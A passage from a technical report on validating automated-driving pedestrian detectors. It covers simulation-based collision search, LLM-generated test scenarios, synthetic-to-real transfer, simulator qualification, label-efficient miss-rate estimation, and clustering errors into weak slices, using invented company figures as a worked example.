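| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not comparable | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST found collisions far more efficiently, but these were much less likely to occur and tended to follow a single pattern. When the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres closer or further away, the trained AST agent caused a collision in all 100 runs of each version. DiFS produced nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the nine collisions, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

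These percentages are not crash rates. The 2,000 random runs show, at 95% confidence, that this scene leads to a collision less than 0.15% of the time under the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues did not reweight the AST or DiFS results to get a closer estimate.

They argue that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This claim is too strong, because the score treats errors at successive moments as independent. Real perception errors persist (one system missed a vehicle for 38 frames in a row), so a steady bias to one side could be far more common than the model predicts. The simulated errors also only shift the other vehicle and never make it disappear. The software never processes an image, so the experiment shows only which perception errors the planner can't tolerate. The company could use such results to set requirements for its detector,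 but it would still have to find out how often the detector makes those errors.

### Scenarios written by language models

Random and optimising searches vary only the parameters that an engineer has listed. A language model can use general knowledge to propose other scenes, such as an ice-cream van hiding a queue of children.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, tested the idea in October on a simulated robot, using two models small enough to run on a laptop. In a circular room, the robot had to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles, which it sensed with seven lidar beams.

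The model Qwen3-coder received a description of the room, the robot, the safety requirements and the task, and wrote layouts four at a time. A second model, Nemotron 3, criticised each layout, and Qwen3-coder revised it. The simulator then ran the layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions or visited under 75% of the tiles on average, the software prompted Qwen3-coder for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompted for layouts unlike the recent ones. The researchers chose a different model as critic because Qwen had been biased towards its own work when used as its own critic.

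The researchers generated 512 layouts with the language model and 512 with each of two random generators, then ran the robot 50 times on each layout, for 25,600 runs per method. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with 1 to 10 random obstacles and 79.6% with 5 to 10. It succeeded less often and collided more on the language model's layouts. One layout with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. The written descriptions also helped the researchers group similar failures.

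The comparison is not quite fair. The language model usually placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. Random layouts had fewer of both on average, so fuller rooms may explain some of the extra failures. A random generator fixed at 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have shown how much the model's layouts contributed. The random layouts also covered the room more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

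The study had no moving obstacles and no camera images, so its evidence is limited to finding weaknesses in navigation. A language model could write scene descriptions for testing a pedestrian detector, but a simulator would still have to render them realistically. The probability of the model generating each scene is also unknown, so nobody can reweight the detector's failures on those scenes to estimate a miss rate.

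### Testing whether synthetic results transfer

The most direct check is to run the same detector on real scenes and synthetic copies of them. The company could rebuild some of its 1,000 recorded encounters and compare the detector's errors on each pair. *WorldLens* (2025) applies a looser version of this check to world models. It runs trained perception models on generated video and treats the drop in their scores as a measure of the gap between real and generated video.

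Average scores can agree when the individual errors don't. Suppose the company compares 200 pairs (invented figures).

| | Found in the synthetic scene | Missed in the synthetic scene |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the real scene | 180 | 8 |
| Missed in the real scene | 10 | 2 |

The miss rates were 6% on real scenes and 5% on synthetic ones, and the results agreed in 91% of pairs. But the synthetic scenes reproduced only 2 of the 12 real misses, and 8 of the 10 synthetic misses did not occur in the paired real scenes. An engineer who used these synthetic scenes to look for weaknesses in the perception system would mostly find misses caused by the simulator.

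For the in-car study, researchers recreated rendered scenes in a real vehicle, and the study reports 89% agreement across 53 pairs of images. They compared individual features, such as the driver's emotion or the presence of a phone, and counted a feature as agreeing if the model was right about it in both images or wrong in both. The result is encouraging for early testing, but the overall figure doesn't show how many of the failures on rendered images also occurred on the real ones. The model often made errors on scenes with luggage in the back or a belted driver in a black shirt.

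A better-looking synthetic image doesn't necessarily make a perception model respond more as it does to the real one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, trained ten image generators to produce counterparts of 96 real street images. They ran three unchanged perception models on both sets: one that predicts steering, one that marks the drivable area and one that marks lane lines. For the generator whose images came closest to their intended appearance, the drivable areas marked on the real and synthetic images had an average overlap of 0.38. The average was 0.58 for another generator, which the researchers classed as a visual failure.

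They also checked whether each model relied on the same parts of both images. For each image, their software searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where the change fell. On 60 further pairs, agreement between outputs had almost no correlation with agreement between these maps (−0.07 to −0.02). A model can therefore give the same output on a synthetic scene while relying on different parts of the image, and that output may not hold when the scene changes.

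The maps are a diagnostic aid, since two ways of computing them gave different rankings of the generators for two of the three models. None of the models detects pedestrians. The company should compare misses first, then use maps as a second check on pairs where the detector succeeds.

Full paired tests of this kind are still uncommon. Only 61 of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed report measures of more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The company also has no recording of a real child at dusk to pair with a synthetic one. It can pair real and synthetic scenes of adults at dusk and of adults emerging between parked cars, and it can build a digital copy of the track test with the dummy. If results transfer well in all three cases, it is reasonable to give the synthetic child some weight, but going from those cases to a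 child at dusk is still an extrapolation.

### Qualifying the simulator

In November 2026 ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it can support the evidence that manufacturers submit under UN Regulation 185, and it works at three levels:

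- the performance of the simulation environment;
- the process by which its makers developed it;
- the way people use it.

For the company, performance would plausibly include the paired tests. Process would cover how the simulator's makers control versions and correct errors. Usage would cover whether engineers use the simulator only for scenes it has been checked for. Usage matters as much as performance, because a simulator that reproduces dry daytime streets well may be useless for testing scenes with a child at dusk.

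The scheme grew out of work with conventional simulators and physical tests. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, by Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues, checked an earlier procedure against track tests at Transport Canada's test centre. The developer Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News that it hopes the document will be extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

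Learned simulators need that extension. Oefinger and colleagues, writing before the standard appeared, argue that existing methods for judging credibility assume a simulator built on known physics. They propose five levels of evidence for world models:

| Level | What the developer shows |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video is coherent and stable |
| L1 | Different actions by the car lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
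| L2 | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator rejects other inputs |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the driving system caused a failure |
| L4 | Results within the stated conditions correlate with real results |

Only L4 would let the company count a simulated result as evidence of safety. The researchers have so far applied L0, L1 and part of L2 to their two models. They note that no general method yet exists for defining the conditions a world model has learned or for reliably detecting inputs outside them. A child stepping out at dusk is rare in driving data, so it is likely to fall outside those conditions. Until such methods exist, the company can use a world model to find scenes worth staging, but it should leave the model's pass rates out of its miss-rate estimate.

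## Measuring error rates with few human labels

Real recordings remain the company's best evidence about its miss rate, and its cars have now recorded 100,000 encounters of 30 frames each, or 3 million frames in total. (All figures about the company are invented.) If a person needed one minute per frame to draw and check the boxes, labelling them all would take 50,000 hours. The company has human labels for only 1,000 encounters, so software has to label the rest.

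Semi-supervised methods combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. They can train a better detector or produce labels for testing one, but testing needs more accurate labels than training does.

### Stretching a few labels

The simplest method is pseudo-labelling. Engineers train a network on the human labels, run it on unlabelled images, treat its confident predictions as labels and retrain it on both sets of labels. *UniLiPs* (2026) generated bounding boxes as pseudo-labels for long-range lidar recordings of motorways. A detector trained on 20% true labels and 80% pseudo-labels performed almost as well as one trained only on true labels.

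Mistakes can reinforce themselves because the retrained network learns to repeat them. Co-teaching reduces this by training two networks side by side, each of which filters out labels that look unreliable before the other learns from them. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) applied co-teaching to driving detectors trained on boxes from a vision-language model. This improved accuracy significantly, and adding even a few human labels improved it further.

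Consistency training needs no pseudo-labels. It adds a second term to the loss:

loss = error on labelled images + w × difference between the outputs for two altered copies of each unlabelled image

The weight w sets how much the second term counts. If the network gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.9 in one copy and 0.4 in a darker one, training brings the two scores closer together. The second term does not penalize a network that misses the pedestrian in both copies.

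Label propagation passes labels between near neighbours, usually by a weighted vote. Suppose an unlabelled encounter has three labelled neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the detector missed the pedestrian only in the first. The estimated probability of a miss is then 0.9/2.2, or 41%. Neighbours can also be close in time. *ALISE* (2025) uses the car's own motion to align lidar points from adjacent frames, which then vote on the labels in the current frame. Voting removes random errors, but if the labeller misses a pedestrian in most frames, the vote can also remove the few correct labels.

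### Labelling with hindsight

A detector in a moving car has a fraction of a second per frame and no access to later frames. Offline auto-labelling software has neither restriction. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *DetZero*, describe a system for lidar that works in three steps:

1. Several large networks detect objects in five combined lidar frames at a time, and the software merges their results.
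2. A tracker links the boxes through the whole recording, first forwards and then backwards, and uses each pass to fill gaps in the other.
3. Further networks collect all the lidar points from each object's track, estimate a single size for the object, smooth its path and update its confidence score.

The backward pass helps label a pedestrian who emerges from behind a van, because it follows the pedestrian from later frames with clear boxes to earlier frames in which only the head was visible. Ma and colleagues report that detectors trained on these labels did as well as or slightly better than detectors trained on human labels.

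Later sightings also help to locate people who are temporarily hidden. *BeyondSight* (2026) measured the position error of labels generated for hidden objects. The error averaged 0.24 metres when the software could interpolate between sightings from before and after, and 0.56 metres when it had to extrapolate. For pedestrians, it averaged 0.37 metres, and 91% of the labels were within a metre. Across all objects, the error rose from 0.14 metres in the first two seconds out of sight to 1.11 metres after four to six seconds.

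Sensors outside the car can detect objects that the car's own sensors miss. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) trained roadside sensors to label traffic for passing cars. Combining these labels with pseudo-labels from the car's own data raised average precision by about 10 points over either source alone. In staged recordings, pedestrians can carry satellite-positioning receivers. *Automated Ground Truth Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users in Automotive Radar Data* (2019) used such receivers to assign radar points to people with precision and recall above 99%. The company can't put receivers on strangers, but it could use staged recordings to check its auto-labeller.

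### How accurate the labels are

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reserves the term "ground truth" for a perfect description of the world. In practice, testers use a reference, which is an approximation from a perception system better than the one under test. Human labels are approximate too. In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), experienced people labelled the same lidar recordings several times, and their 3D boxes overlapped by only about 81% on average. Automatic boxes were roughly as close to the official labels. This comparison measures how well boxes fit around objects and provides little information about how many objects nobody labelled.

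In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026) auto-labelled 941 lidar frames from Munich streets and fine-tuned four detectors on them. They then compared the auto-labeller's boxes and the detectors' boxes with 1,854 human-checked boxes in 86 other frames. The table gives average precision for the auto-labels and for the strongest detector.

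| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-labels | 79.6% | 51.7% | 60.2% |
| VoxelNeXt before fine-tuning | 79.3% | 51.8% | 59.5% |
| VoxelNeXt after fine-tuning on auto-labels | 83.5% | 70.5% | 77.7% |

The auto-labels' main weakness was recall, yet all four detectors were better than the labels they learned from. The auto-labels are therefore useful for training but unreliable for testing. If the company scored the improved detector against them, it would count many correctly detected pedestrians as false positives. The auto-labels may also be worse than the table shows, because the human checkers started from the automatic boxes and could easily have overlooked people the software missed.

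Published accuracy figures often hide low recall. *SplatLabel* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure the accuracy of pseudo-labels only on the points that a method labeled, so a method can improve its score by skipping hard points.

A common compromise is to automate labelling but send low-confidence cases to people. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measured this trade-off for labels used to test parking-space detection. Full automation gave an F1 score of 79.2% (F1 combines precision and recall). Sending low-confidence cases to people raised it to 90% for 29.3% of the manual effort. Reaching 100% took about 90% of the effort, so many of the remaining errors evidently had high confidence scores. The problem is worse for missed pedestrians, because an object that the automatic labeller never detected has no confidence score.

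### When the labeller and the detector miss the same people

Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 pedestrians and an auto-labeller misses 8. If the labeller's misses are independent of the detector's, the miss rate measured against the automatic labels is still about 10%, because the labeller omits about the same share of detected and undetected pedestrians. But if an equally accurate labeller's 8 misses are all among the detector's 10, the labels contain 92 pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 2, and the measured rate falls to 2.2%.

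The second case is more realistic when both networks learned from similar data or use the same camera. Adding networks doesn't necessarily help. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test drive at 25 mph in which every model in a group initially failed to detect the same object. Anyone using their agreement as a label would have marked the road as empty. The company should therefore prefer a labeller that uses lidar and later frames and was trained on different data, and it still needs people to measure the remaining errors.

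### Correcting the automatic miss rate

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct an estimate based on many automatic labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that for averages it is the same as the "difference estimator" long known in survey sampling:

corrected rate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum covers the N automatically labelled encounters, where f is 1 if the automatic labels show a miss and 0 otherwise. The second covers the n encounters with both kinds of label, where y is the human result. If the two samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval is

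corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (y − f)/n + variance of f/N)

The automatic labels show a miss in 2.0% of the company's 100,000 encounters. In the 1,000 encounters that people labelled, the automatic labels show 20 misses. The human labels add 8 and remove 2, for a total of 26, or 2.6%. The correction is (8 − 2)/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, which raises the 2.0% rate to 2.6%.

Among the 1,000 human-labeled encounters, y − f is 1 in eight, −1 in two and 0 in the other 990, so its variance is about 0.00996. The variance of f is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The margin of the 95% interval is therefore 1.96 × √(0.00996/1,000 + 0.0196/100,000), or about 0.6 points. The human labels alone would give the same 2.6% estimate with a margin of about 1.0 point, and the company would need about 2,500 human labels to reduce that margin to 0.6 points.

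The gain depends on how often people and software disagree about individual encounters. If people still found 26 misses and software 20, but only 6 were the same, there would be 34 disagreements instead of 10. The margin would grow to about 1.15 points, worse than ignoring the automatic labels. Multiplying the automatic labels by a weight λ between 0 and 1 in both sums prevents this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic labels are biased. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data. In this example, λ would be about 0.28 and the margin just under 1.0 point.

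The interval is valid only under certain conditions:

- The human-labelled encounters and the rest come from the same distribution. If people labelled summer recordings and the other 99,000 encounters include winter ones, the correction may be wrong. The simplest safeguard is to pick the 1,000 at random from the whole pool.
- The labeller did not learn from the 1,000 encounters used to correct it. If labels are too scarce to set some aside, Zrnic (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offers a method that uses them for both training and correction.
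- The encounters are independent. If those from the same drive are as alike as assumed earlier, the margin grows from 0.6 to about 0.9 points.
- The sample contains enough disagreements for the normal approximation behind the formula. Ten is few. If the labeller erred equally often in both directions, a split as uneven as 8 to 2 would still occur about 11% of the time.

The last condition limits the method's use for very safe detectors. If people and software agreed on all 1,000 encounters, the formula would give almost no uncertainty, but the company could only rule out rates of overlooked misses above 0.3%. To rule out rates above its limit of 1 in 10,000, it would still need about 30,000 human-labelled encounters, however many automatic labels it had.

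The correction also covers only encounters in the pool. If the auto-labeller picked the 100,000 encounters, they exclude any pedestrian it never found. People must therefore also review a random sample of clips in which the auto-labeller found nobody. Suppose there are 2 million such clips, and reviewers check 1,000 of them and find one pedestrian in the car's path. That suggests about 2,000 encounters outside the pool. If the detector missed them all, the overall miss rate would be 4.5% rather than 2.6%. But one find in 1,000 clips is compatible with anything from about 50 to 11,000 such encounters, so a good part of the labelling budget should go to this check.

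### Choosing which encounters people label

Random selection uses most of the human labels on easy encounters. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, samples each one and weights the results by group size. Suppose clustering produces an easy group of 90,000 encounters with a miss rate of 1% and a hard group of 10,000 with a miss rate of 17%. The overall rate is again 2.6%. The table shows approximate margins of error for 1,000 human labels without automatic correction.

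| Selection | Labels in the easy group | Labels in the hard group | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 900 | About 100 | 0.99 points |
| In proportion to group size | 900 | 100 | 0.94 points |
| Best split for these miss rates | 700 | 300 | 0.79 points |
| Nearly all in the hard group | 100 | 900 | 1.77 points |

The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives more labels to groups that are large or have variable results. But the company must guess the miss rates before it has the labels. If it wrongly assumes that the easy group has almost no misses, it can end up with the split in the last row, which is worse than random selection.

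*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices for judging language models' answers. The study formed ten strata from the automatic scores and sampled each in proportion to its size. Adding a prediction-based correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00–5.27%, since stratification had already captured most of the information in the scores. On one dataset, using a pilot sample to set how many answers to label in each stratum lowered the error for 17 of 19 systems, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time.

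*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for estimating the accuracy of image classifiers on many datasets. Stratified sampling was up to ten times as efficient as random sampling on some datasets and no better on others. Strata based on predicted accuracy generally did better than strata based on image embeddings, and Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling. Grouping by the predicted chance of a miss would therefore probably give a more precise estimate of the overall rate than the company's scene clusters, which are still useful for making sure that every kind of scene gets some labels.

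Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced, chooses individual examples. A second model predicts the loss on each unlabelled example, and the software picks examples with a high predicted loss more often. As in importance sampling, a weight on each result corrects for this:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the labelling budget, and qₘ is the probability that the software would pick the m-th example it chose. If all remaining examples are equally likely to be picked, every weight is 1. With 100,000 encounters and 1,000 labels, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under random selection has a weight of 0.11, while one that was a tenth as likely has a weight of 9.9. As in importance sampling, a single unexpected miss can move the estimate a lot. Engineers make a small share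 of the picks at random so that every encounter has a real chance of selection.

Active testing works well only if it accurately predicts where the errors are. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that plain active testing did worse than random sampling on two image-classification datasets with 500 labels. They attribute this to a second model that predicted the losses poorly. Their method adds the correction from prediction-powered inference and picks examples where the corrected result is still uncertain. It beat random sampling in all but one setting, where the two were about equal, and its intervals reached their intended coverage.

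In *MetaAT*, Su, Li and colleagues extended active testing to segmentation and object detection. They trained a vision transformer to predict the loss in each region of an image, and used the predictions to select which regions people should label. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, labelling 0.07% of the data gave an estimated loss within 1.36% of the true value. Across four segmentation datasets with whole-image labels, the average error was 8.2%, against 13.5% for random sampling. Two older active methods did no better than random sampling, with errors of 14.2% and 16.0%. For object detection on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the error was 68% lower than with random sampling.

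These are errors in estimating a network's average loss, which is easier than estimating the rate of rare misses. For detection, MetaAT also predicts the loss from the detector's own features, which may contain almost no information about a pedestrian the detector missed.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues' *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested that assumption by re-annotating four public datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Expert reviewers then estimated that the original labels left out 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI. The new labels still left out 3.8% in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

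The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the dataset's creators deliberately left unlabelled, and many of the missing objects are tiny. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing boxes amount to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that KITTI's labels miss between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the minimum object size and the level of annotator agreement required.

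More complete labels changed the detectors' scores considerably. The table gives mean average precision for three of the six detectors that Penquitt and colleagues tested.

| Detector | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5% | 27.3% | 38.2% | 42.5% |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7% | 26.7% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 43.8% |

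The first two detectors were trained on KITTI and had probably learned to ignore the objects its annotators ignored. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable, but Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI.

They also tested software that searches for label errors. The best method simply ranked a detector's apparent false positives by confidence, and it outperformed three specialised methods. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were real errors. It is a reasonable way to find labels worth rechecking, but it can't find a person that both the annotator and the detector missed.

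Even a few labeling errors can noticeably change the company's estimate. If its annotators overlooked three misses among the 1,000 encounters, the corrected rate should be 2.9% instead of 2.6%. That shift is half as large as the stated margin, and the interval doesn't account for it. Two people should therefore label each encounter independently, and a third should settle disagreements. None of them should see the automatic boxes first. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a suggested class raised its average share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but found no such effect in KITTI.

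### Estimating accuracy without any labels

When its cars enter a new city, a company may want to estimate the detector's error rate before anyone has labelled a frame there. One approach is to reweight old results to match the new conditions. If the detector missed 2% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in rain, and rain accounts for 30% of encounters in the new city, the expected miss rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such estimates usually assume that only the mix of inputs changes and the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. The company's calculation also assumes that rain in the new city is no harder for the detector than rain at home, which would be false if the streets were darker or the lens dirtier.

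Other methods use the detector's confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared a confidence-based estimate with one that measures how far the detector's outputs have moved from the distribution of its training labels. The second estimate was less sensitive to changes in the detector's predictions, and most of its errors stayed below 0.1, or ten percentage points. But an error of that size is far too large for measuring a miss rate of 2.6%.

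*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether a detector draws the same boxes on altered copies of an image. On KITTI and Open Images, another public dataset, the score agreed more than 90% of the time with measures that use labels. This makes it useful for comparing detectors or noticing a sudden decline. But it can't detect a pedestrian missed in every copy, because there are no boxes around that person to compare. A steady score therefore does not show that the miss rate is unchanged, though a drop is a good reason to send a new random sample to human annotators.

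## Finding the kinds of scene in which the network fails

The company's best estimate is that its detector misses 2.6% of pedestrians, but this average doesn't show which kinds of scene the misses occur in. Engineers therefore look for weak slices. A slice is a describable subset of the test data, such as pedestrians partly hidden at night, and it is weak if its miss rate is much higher than elsewhere. A confirmed weak slice is evidence of a functional insufficiency, and its description often helps identify the triggering condition.

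### From a pile of errors to a testable statement

The work leads from individual misses to a statement that new data could refute:

1. Collect the misses and check their labels, so that annotation mistakes drop out.
2. Group them, either by attributes named in advance or by similarities that software finds.
3. Describe what the members of each group have in common.
4. Count the successes that fit the same description, and calculate a miss rate.
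5. Write down the slice, the metric and the threshold.
6. Test the statement on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. Suppose the 26 misses in the company's 1,000 labelled encounters are distributed as follows (invented figures).

| Encounters | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clearly visible | 640 | 11 | 1.7% |
| Day, partly hidden | 160 | 5 | 3.1% |
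| Night, clearly visible | 160 | 5 | 3.1% |
| Night, partly hidden | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |

The network's weakness appears only when the number of misses is divided by the number of encounters. The miss counts alone are higher by day than by night, and the last row does not stand out.

"The detector struggles at night" is too vague to test. A better statement is "At night, when something covers between 10% and 50% of a pedestrian in the car's path, the detector fails to find that person by 48 metres in more than 3% of encounters." Two people could apply this to the same recordings and get the same count. The 3% is a threshold for calling the slice weak and is far above the company's tolerable miss rate.

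### Slices named in advance

Engineers can often name likely weaknesses before testing. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for example, compared miss rates for pedestrians with and without a hidden lower-body joint. Naming slices in advance keeps the number of comparisons small but can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought of.

Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes a method called semantic concept testing. Researchers modified the CARLA simulator to export a description of every scene along with the image and its labels. They trained a network to assign a class to each pixel, then compared its overlap score for pedestrians across scenes with different features. In one test, they moved a single pedestrian around an otherwise unchanged street. The score fell with distance, as expected, but the pattern was not symmetric, so distance was not the only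 cause.

The causes of a failure are hard to separate in recordings. A low score for one feature may come from a combination of location, contrast and occlusion. In the company's recordings, for example, partly hidden pedestrians at night might also wear darker coats. A simulator can render the same crossing by day and by night, with and without a parked car in front of the pedestrian. If the network misses the pedestrian much more often only when it is dark and the car is there, the combination matters, at least in the simulator.

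Whether a slice of the data looks weak can also depend on what it is compared with. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports error rates for five slices of a dataset with about 202,600 examples. The largest slice held 6% of the examples, had an error rate of 61.8% and accounted for nearly two-thirds of all errors. Another slice had an error rate of 5.0%. That is slightly better than the overall rate of 5.6%, which the largest slice had greatly raised, but more than three times the 1.5% rate in the data outside the five slices.

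### Grouping errors by similarity

Software can also group errors without using named attributes. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, HUDD, in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. It groups errors by the parts of the network that contributed most to the wrong output.

HUDD begins at the output and passes a relevance score back through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 has two inputs, and the first contributed three times as much as the second, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The scores for one layer form a heatmap. For each layer, HUDD measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of errors and applies hierarchical clustering. It then keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters. An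 engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names the likely cause.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes SAFE as a replacement for HUDD. SAFE doesn't need access to the network under test. A separate network, trained on everyday photographs, turns each image on which the tested network failed into a list of features. SAFE reduces the number of features and then uses DBSCAN, the density-based method, to group errors that look alike, whatever happened inside the tested network. In the slowest case, extracting features took about 3.5 minutes, while HUDD needed 65 minutes to compute its heatmaps.

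The researchers tested HUDD and SAFE on the same six networks. Four monitor the people inside a car, using simulated images, and the other two classify real photographs of traffic signs and of faces with or without eyeglasses, so none detects pedestrians. For three of the simulated cases, the researchers knew which settings were likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. They counted a cluster as explained if its images had similar values for such a setting. 57% to 88% of HUDD's clusters met this criterion, and SAFE's medians ranged from 86% to 100%.

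People also have to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common. Attaoui and colleagues showed SAFE's clusters to 19 doctoral students, who chose from a list of possible causes. They were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but five images were evidently enough. However, choosing from a list is easier than naming an unexpected cause.

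### How much the clusters help with retraining

Both methods also use the error clusters to choose new training images. The software searches a pool of unlabelled images for those closest to the clusters, people label them, and engineers retrain the network. The table gives accuracy on the test set, including for a control that used randomly chosen images instead.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
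|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| Head pose | 44.1% | 66.3% | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Face landmarks | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% | 79.2% |
| Traffic signs | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The reported gains, up to 30 percentage points for HUDD and 34 for SAFE, come mostly from having more training data. HUDD beat random selection by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and SAFE beat it by 0.5 to 5.3. SAFE's largest advantage was on face landmarks, where it also selected more images for labelling than HUDD did (659 compared with 502).

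Even these smaller differences probably overstate the benefit of selecting images. The researchers used the test-set errors to form clusters, used the clusters to choose new training images, and then measured the gain on the same test set. The selected images, unlike the random ones, were therefore suited to that test set's particular errors.

### Which clustering method finds the causes

Engineers rarely know the true cause of a natural error, so they can't easily check whether a cluster is right. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues avoided this problem by creating errors with known causes. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed. The nine alterations were noise, blur, darkness, wrong scaling, a hand over the face, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses and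 an unfamiliar object on the seat. They mixed the resulting errors with natural ones and ran 99 combinations of feature extraction, dimension reduction and clustering on six automotive networks. Two of the networks use real road images, one to predict the steering angle and the other to locate cars.

A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have the same known cause. A cause counts as found if at least 90% of the images in some cluster have it. The four combinations in the table all used UMAP to reduce the features to two dimensions. Each cause counts once for every network the researchers tested it on, which makes 29 in total. The column for rare causes, those behind less than 18% of the errors, comes from a separate experiment that varied how common each cause was.

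| Feature network and clustering method | Average purity | Causes found, of 29 | Rare causes found | Clusters to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 85% | 174 |
| ResNet-50, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 71% | 179 |
| Inception-V3, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 82% | 161 |
| VGG-16, k-means | 91.0% | 20 | 46% | 24 |

K-means produced far fewer clusters to inspect but missed more than half of the rare causes. For safety work, finding more of these causes is worth the effort of inspecting extra clusters. No combination was good at finding causes that accounted for less than 5% of the errors, and these could include the dangerous ones that a company most wants to find.

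The high purity also warrants some caution, because blur, darkness and scaling change the whole image, which makes them easier to group than a subtle natural cause, and because the calculation ignored clusters that contained only natural errors. The VGG-16 and DBSCAN combination had a purity of 87% on natural errors from three of the networks.

The company's 26 misses are too few for any of these methods, since the networks in the HUDD study had between 506 and 5,371 errors each. But its automatic labels show a miss in 2% of 100,000 encounters, which gives about 2,000 possible misses for people to check and software to cluster. The company should cluster crops around the labelled pedestrian, because most of a full frame is road and buildings. The possible misses don't include pedestrians that both the detector and the automatic labeller missed.

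### Slices described in words

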